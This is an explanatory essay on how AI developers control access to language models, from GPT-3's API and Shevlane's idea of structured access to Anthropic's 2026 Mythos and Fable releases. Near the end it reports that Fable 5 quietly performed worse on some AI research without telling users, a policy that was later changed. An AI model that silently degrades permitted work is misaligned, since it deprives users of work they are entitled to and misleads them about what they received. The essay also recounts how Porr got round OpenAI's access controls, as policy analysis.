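VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 to produce 4.5 billion words a day. Nobody could read that much, so OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text by type. One looked for political text in case somebody used GPT-3 for election propaganda. Cameron wanted technology to do 95% of the work.

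Quotas limited how much text each user could generate, and users had to apply for more. This made spam harder to produce in bulk and protected the model from theft. A rival can train a copy on another model's outputs, especially if the outputs include the probabilities of many possible next words. By default, the API showed only the five most likely. Robin thought only the largest customers used GPT-3 enough to steal it this way.

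OpenAI also capped the length of each output at first, because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. Tests of longer outputs showed that the cap had made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) said that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. Zelikman had made much the same argument about astroturfing in 2019.

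As a last resort, OpenAI could withdraw a user's access to GPT-3, and the user would have no copy of the model. By March 2022 it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. When it searched the internet for misuse of GPT-2, it had found almost none. The contrast is good evidence that a developer can see more misuse through an API than after releasing a model, although the count is OpenAI's own and covers only the actors it caught. OpenAI also admitted responding more slowly where it had no clear policy.

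OpenAI later dropped the review. From 25 October 2022, developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* credited better automated monitoring for the change. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported in March 2023 that OpenAI also justified it by saying it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications. A high approval rate is weak evidence that a review is unnecessary, since developers who expect a review may change their plans beforehand or not apply.

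### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, an online adventure game, players type what their characters do and a language model continues the story. In early 2021, when the game ran on GPT-3, some players used it to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's maker, to prevent this, and Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*.

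TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021) reported that the filter could also block innocent text, such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Latitude later apologised to its players in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It said OpenAI had given it little time to build its own filter, and that the alternative was to adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude's staff read players' stories until August 2021, which many players considered an invasion of privacy. Its software also banned some players by mistake, and some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on unsafe material, and it said OpenAI's original model contained such material too.

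Latitude says it noticed that players were publishing the stories and contacted OpenAI itself, though people usually credit OpenAI's monitoring with discovering them. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could see private text and Latitude could see what players published. Either way, OpenAI had real power over Latitude, which believed that OpenAI might shut the game down and changed its product within weeks. But OpenAI could enforce its rules only while its customers had no better alternative. Latitude and its players bore most of the burden of OpenAI's demand, and Latitude later switched to another main AI provider.

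### The self-help blog

Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, got round the controls in summer 2020 without using any technical skill. He had no access to the API, but a doctoral student with access agreed to run his prompts. For about two weeks, Porr published roughly one self-help post a day. He wrote the title, a summary and the opening sentences, chose among five to ten continuations by GPT-3, and edited the result very lightly. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) reported that one post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

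TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) questioned whether the blog proved that GPT-3 had fooled its readers. The blog had 26,000 views but only 60 subscribers, and readers can vote for a post just because they like its headline. For OpenAI, though, the important point was that it had not noticed the blog. Porr stopped because he had finished his experiment.

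A classifier would not have flagged advice about overthinking. The posts were deceptive only because Porr published them as a person's work, and OpenAI could not see where its users published. The waiting list did not help either, because it screened the account holder and not the person who wrote the prompts. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* later required writers to disclose the role of AI so clearly that no reader could miss it. That rule would have covered Porr's posts, but OpenAI would still have had to find them to enforce it.

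### How researchers reacted

Even some people who wanted the weights published admitted that the API was convenient. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, now helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that was trying to copy GPT-3. When the group published a model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, people constantly complained that they could not run it. Leahy estimated that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed that an API was in some ways more open than a download. OpenAI also learned about GPT-3 from its users. Cameron said that they wrote better prompts and got much better results than OpenAI's researchers had when trying to make the model write software.

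OpenAI gave some academics free access to GPT-3. Cameron counted more than 15 universities on the programme, compared with four partner institutions for GPT-2. But quotas made research awkward. A student who worked with Frankie, an NLP researcher, had to ration her experiments each month. One group with free access used GPT-3 so heavily that it was among OpenAI's three largest users for a couple of weeks, and the company had to discuss the bill with the group.

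Marcus and Davis (2020) complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests for research access while letting journalists use the model, so a colleague with an account had to run their tests. They considered OpenAI's conduct a breach of scientific ethics, especially for a company controlled by a non-profit. Because they were among GPT-3's harshest critics and argued that it did not understand what it wrote, OpenAI's failure to give them access looked bad whatever the reason.

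The API also gave researchers only shallow access to GPT-3. They could measure its biases, truthfulness and mathematical ability, and many did. They could not look at its weights or at the activity inside the network as it processed a sentence, which Leahy considered far more interesting than its output. They also could not search the training data. Jan, another NLP researcher, pointed out that without the data nobody could tell whether GPT-3 had solved a new problem or memorised the answer from the internet. Robin replied that researchers still understood so little about small models that they did not need the largest ones to study how networks work. This is a fair answer to Leahy, but it does not address Jan's complaint, because studying a small model would not reveal what GPT-3 had memorised.

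#### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. It promised that API customers would see no change. Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI's announcement did not. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, wrote on Twitter that this looked like the opposite of open and that Microsoft had essentially captured the company.

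The licence did not end existing users' access to GPT-3, but it made OpenAI's safety argument harder for outsiders to judge. A company that has sold special rights to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, even if it stops worrying about misuse.

### The copies took two years

Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2, but he wanted to publish a copy of GPT-3. He expected later models to be dangerous and thought researchers without much money needed to study this one first. He also believed that OpenAI had done nearly all the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed every other lab that making models larger worked.

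EleutherAI knew roughly what to build but lacked the hardware. GPT-2 could generally fit on one graphics chip, but the group had to split a model of GPT-3's size across many machines, which Leahy said he could not have done alone. Google gave the group free computing, as it had for the GPT-2 copies. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI by then, objected in March 2021 that this let Google help release such models while avoiding responsibility for them. Google's computing was not enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a full-sized copy. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, offered to buy chips and let EleutherAI train on them in return for advice and testing. A global chip shortage delayed the order.

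| Released | Model | Builder | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6B | Anyone |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20B | Anyone |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175B | Researchers whose requests Meta approved, for non-commercial use |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176B | Anyone who accepted the licence |

Meta was the first to offer outsiders the weights of a model as large as GPT-3, though only researchers could apply. BigScience, a collaboration of researchers organised by the AI company Hugging Face, let anyone download its model, BLOOM. BLOOM's licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses, such as spreading false information to hurt people. These terms were stricter than OpenAI's request to GPT-2's users, but BigScience couldn't monitor what people did with their copies.

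People outside the large labs therefore waited about 26 months after the GPT-3 paper for a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, compared with four to seven months for GPT-2. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best". Other companies caught up sooner, but they either kept their largest models private or, like AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere, sold access through APIs with rules similar to OpenAI's.

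Most of the extra delay came from the cost of training, but the API contributed by keeping the weights private and giving people less reason to build their own model. Comparing models by parameter count also oversimplifies the gap. A spammer might have found EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model good enough a year earlier. A business comparing BLOOM with the API in 2022 would have found that OpenAI now offered versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which developers overwhelmingly preferred to the original.

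Large models were also hard to run, even when their weights were published. BLOOM's weights took up 352 gigabytes. In January 2023, Willison ran the model by downloading 8 gigabytes of the weights and joining a network of volunteers whose machines shared the rest.

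## How Shevlane used the two cases to define structured access

OpenAI's API let outsiders use GPT-3 while the company kept some control over how they used it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) presented this kind of arrangement as a general way to deploy AI systems safely. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer constructs by technical and often bureaucratic means. The interaction must prevent harmful use, whether intentional or not, and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version.

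The idea also applies outside AI. Some biology laboratories print DNA for customers, who could use it for research or for a weapon. The laboratories screen each order and send out the DNA without giving customers the printer.

### Two kinds of control

Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients.

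Controls on modification and reproduction are meant to stop people from getting around the controls on use. If the company publishes its limited model, a user can retrain it on medical texts. If it also publishes the training code and data, someone can repeat the training without the safety measures. The most basic protection is to keep the model, code and data private and secure them against theft. Quotas like GPT-3's also help prevent copying.

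An API alone does not meet this definition, since a developer could run one without any rules or monitoring. The definition also does not require an API. Shevlane describes experimental methods for protecting a model that runs on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. He considers this difficult because the developer cannot see what happens on the user's computer. But some developers may have to let their models run locally, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot depend on a constant internet connection.

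### Information and tools

A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool for tasks such as writing essays or sorting messages. Someone who downloads the weights gets both. Structured access offers more control because it lets people use the tool remotely without giving them the information needed to recreate it.

Before 2022, researchers who discussed publication norms had mostly asked which information to release, an approach Shevlane calls selective disclosure. This works well for facts, since a hospital can publish the number of patients with a disease and keep their names private, but it works badly for models, because the weights used to write spam can't be separated from those used to explain algebra. Anyone with enough information to run the model can therefore use it for anything it can do.

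Microsoft ran into this problem in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot inspired by GPT-2. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that produces text from it. People couldn't get any replies without that code, but those who found substitute code online could get every kind of reply. Once a developer publishes information, recipients can also pass it on, and nobody can take it back.

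Shevlane admits that the separation between tool and information is imperfect. Someone who had never seen a car would learn something about how it works by driving one, and anyone who used GPT-3 learned at least that such a model was possible.

### Why GPT-3 qualifies and GPT-2 does not

Shevlane calls GPT-3 "an early example of structured access". OpenAI controlled how people used the model through rules, reviews and monitoring, and controlled access to the weights by keeping them on its own servers. These controls sometimes failed, but the arrangement still fits Shevlane's definition because it was designed to impose both kinds of control.

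OpenAI's only real control over how people used GPT-2 was to withhold the larger sizes for a time. Shevlane considers size a very imprecise control because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, not just at generating fake news. Anyone who downloaded a model could also alter it freely. Shevlane therefore writes that GPT-2 "should not be considered an example of structured access" and classes it as selective disclosure.

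Two imaginary users, a spammer and a teacher who wants to build a mathematics tutor, illustrate the difference. Both could download the smallest GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest in November, so the delay held back the teacher for as long as the spammer. Once they had the weights, the spammer could fine-tune the model on sales emails and the teacher could fine-tune it on worked problems, without OpenAI knowing.

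With GPT-3, OpenAI could treat the spammer and the teacher differently. Its rules banned spam, while its documentation indicated that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. The teacher could set that limit in the prompt. Shevlane's sample prompt contains two mathematical questions with their answers, then a question about the 1996 American presidential election with a polite refusal. Each pupil's question goes at the end, and GPT-3 should follow the pattern. If the spammer posed as a teacher to get access, OpenAI could notice that the prompts had changed and close the account. But a spammer who sent modest amounts of ordinary-looking text might escape notice, as Liam Porr did with his self-help blog.

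In the thesis, Shevlane argues that finer controls also changed which risks OpenAI considered. Its GPT-3 guidelines covered medical diagnosis, the extraction of personal information and the classification of people by protected characteristics. OpenAI had not mentioned any of these when discussing GPT-2, though GPT-2 could probably have done some of them. Shevlane concedes that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had more time to think. Still, a company has little reason to study a risk in detail when it can only publish a model or wait.

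The API also made release decisions reversible. OpenAI could offer the largest GPT-3 model immediately, rather than releasing one size at a time, and narrow the permitted uses later. Restricting uses becomes harder as a product succeeds, however, because banning an established use hurts paying customers.

### A temporary lead

Shevlane classifies the two releases differently but sees the API as a natural progression from the staged release. In both cases, OpenAI had a model that others could not yet match and used that lead to influence how people got access. Robin's phrase "unfinished business" refers to the same continuity.

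This was a reversal for OpenAI. When the company was founded in 2015, an interviewer asked Elon Musk and Sam Altman whether making AI freely available would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that if many people had AIs, those AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. By 2020 the company was relying on the idea that a developer can prevent misuse by keeping control of the model.

Shevlane thinks this strategy succeeds only under two conditions. First, no equivalent model can be freely available without controls, or people who dislike the rules will use that one. Second, the developer must be good at letting legitimate users in and keeping abusers out. Several companies can offer similar models as long as they all control them, as Cohere and AI21 did. Shevlane found that several mentions of AI21's name in its terms of use mistakenly linked to OpenAI's Charter.

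The cost of computing power delayed uncontrolled equivalents of GPT-3. Shevlane calls this protection a compute moat. While few organisations can afford to train a certain kind of model, they can decide how people use it, and a government has fewer developers to regulate. Robin described models as "basically like compressed compute", because computing power was the scarcest ingredient in GPT-3. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, depended more on clever methods, which a rival could copy cheaply once it knew them.

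Robin expected training costs to become a stronger barrier if they rose from millions of dollars to billions, since no cloud company would give away that much computing. But the barrier stops only those who cannot pay, and a company that can pay removes it for everyone if it publishes its model's weights. Meta partly did this in 2022, when it gave approved researchers a model of GPT-3's size.

The API also did nothing to control the spread of ideas. As Leahy had complained, the GPT-3 paper had already revealed the main idea, and several Chinese groups soon built large models of their own. Shevlane compares this criticism of the API to the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. A strategy that depends on staying ahead is especially vulnerable to this problem, since each demonstration of the lead gives competitors a reason to catch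 up.

Shevlane warns that this is his interpretation and that many decision-makers at OpenAI may never have thought of GPT-3 in these terms. The strategy may have emerged mainly as a way to do business, with protection against misuse as a bonus. Robin seemed to share Shevlane's interpretation. But Jack Clark, the former policy director, was urging governments to pay for academics to train large models, which would undermine the strategy if the academics published them. The case for structured access does not depend on OpenAI's motives, but those motives matter for predicting whether a company will keep its controls when they become expensive.

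### Who sets the rules

The obvious objection to structured access is that it gives companies too much power. A developer that sells access decides who may use an important technology, has a financial interest in that decision and may not have to explain it to anyone.

Shevlane replies that publishing weights does not distribute the power people care about. He draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished a freedom to act from a power over what others may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. If "democratising" AI means deciding collectively how people may use it, open release makes this harder, because no one can enforce the decision.

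He also doubts that wider access makes society more equal. When handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit most, because they have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance.

Shevlane's proposed remedy is for outsiders to make or supervise the rules. Governments could forbid developers to provide their models for certain uses, as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. An independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may do what with them. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* also suggests that OpenAI could delegate its decisions to a neutral third party. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, agreed that small companies should not be making these choices but said that without regulation or norms, they had to.

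This reply shows that structured access could be accountable, but not that it will be. The developer has its power from the first day, whereas the outside body may arrive years later or never, and a profitable company has reason to resist it. Hohfeld's distinction also overlooks the protection from the developer that users of open models gain. OpenAI could make Latitude change AI Dungeon within weeks, but it couldn't do the same to a business that ran GPT-2 on its own computers. The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance better than writing, where a student or a small company may benefit a great deal. Central control over access also helps whichever government holds it, so Shevlane claims that APIs are the more democratic arrangement only in democratic countries.

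### What researchers need

Outside researchers could hold a developer to account if they could study its models properly. Shevlane proposed that researchers send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on the private model and return the results. He also wanted developers to provide versions of a model saved at different stages of training, so that researchers could see when an ability appeared.

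Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access researchers needed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models from inside the company. Of the 18 by academics, 10 used only open models and 5 used only an API.

How often papers relied on an API alone depended heavily on the kind of research. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety did so, because this work mainly required sending prompts and reading the answers. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making a system behave as its users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings) did. The sample began with publications from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how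 much of the field has inside access. It is better evidence of what access different methods require.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Researchers also made mistakes because of poor information. One writer assumed that OpenAI had trained a model on human feedback, used this to explain the model's odd behaviour, and learned after publication that the assumption was wrong.

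Bucknall and Trager recommended separate "research APIs". Researchers could use these to find out which model they were using and how the developer had trained it, see the probabilities behind its outputs, and fine-tune it. Developers would keep old versions available so that others could repeat experiments, and would offer families of related models for comparison. Trusted researchers would get deeper access than others, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and a board would weigh each project's benefits and drawbacks.

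These proposals would fix much of what researchers disliked about the GPT-3 API, but they would also make secrets easier to leak. Even disclosing a model's size can give rivals a target. Confidentiality agreements might prevent researchers from publishing the evidence for their conclusions. The board would be independent of the company's own research, but not necessarily of the company. If the board were part of the company, a critic whose application was rejected would have the same grievance that Marcus and Davis had in 2020.

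### The two conditions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has not used structured access for every model since GPT-3. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Users can alter these models, so their release doesn't meet Shevlane's definition of structured access, for the same reason GPT-2's didn't. Once such models are public, API controls can prevent only misuse that requires a more capable model.

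Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, took a much more restrictive approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to its launch partners, including large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June.

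The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* called this a repeat of OpenAI's move in 2019, except that Anthropic had "real evidence" (thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers), while OpenAI had mostly a forecast about fake text. We can therefore infer little about Mythos from Sam Altman's later view that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced.

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview resembles OpenAI's release of GPT-2 more in its reasons than in its method. Users reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through cloud services, including Amazon's, where access was limited to a list of approved organisations (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). This procedural use control is much closer to GPT-3's private beta than to GPT-2's staged release. The delay also had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's in 2019, because software makers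 can repair a flaw, while nobody had a comparable way to repair readers' trust in text.

Anthropic said it needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before it could release such models generally, according to 9to5Mac (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards of this kind. By November it was offering one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for vetted security and biology organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. By that measure, the safeguards are a much more precise control than model size was for GPT-2. Mythos users have less privacy, however, since Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety.

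Fable 5 also gave critics of centralised power a good example. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reported that the model had performed worse on some AI research without notifying the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Public anger quickly led Anthropic to change the policy so that the model would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would notify the user either way. But Anthropic still decided for itself which research to restrict, in a field where it competes.

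Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time because of American export controls, then restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. This supports Shevlane's claim that states can regulate a model more easily when its developer keeps the weights. It also shows that customers can lose access through a decision they have no part in.

The other condition, that no uncontrolled equivalent is available, seems harder to meet now than it was for GPT-3. From January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of abilities, according to Epoch AI, a research group. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, since developers can train a model to do well on questions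 they have seen. Even a ten-month gap is much shorter than the 26 months people waited for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size.

An average lag does not show when a particular dangerous ability will become available to everyone. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. This is easier than discovering a flaw unaided, because a fix shows an attacker where to look. But the result means that organisations with early access to Mythos must both write fixes and get them onto people's computers before open models catch up.
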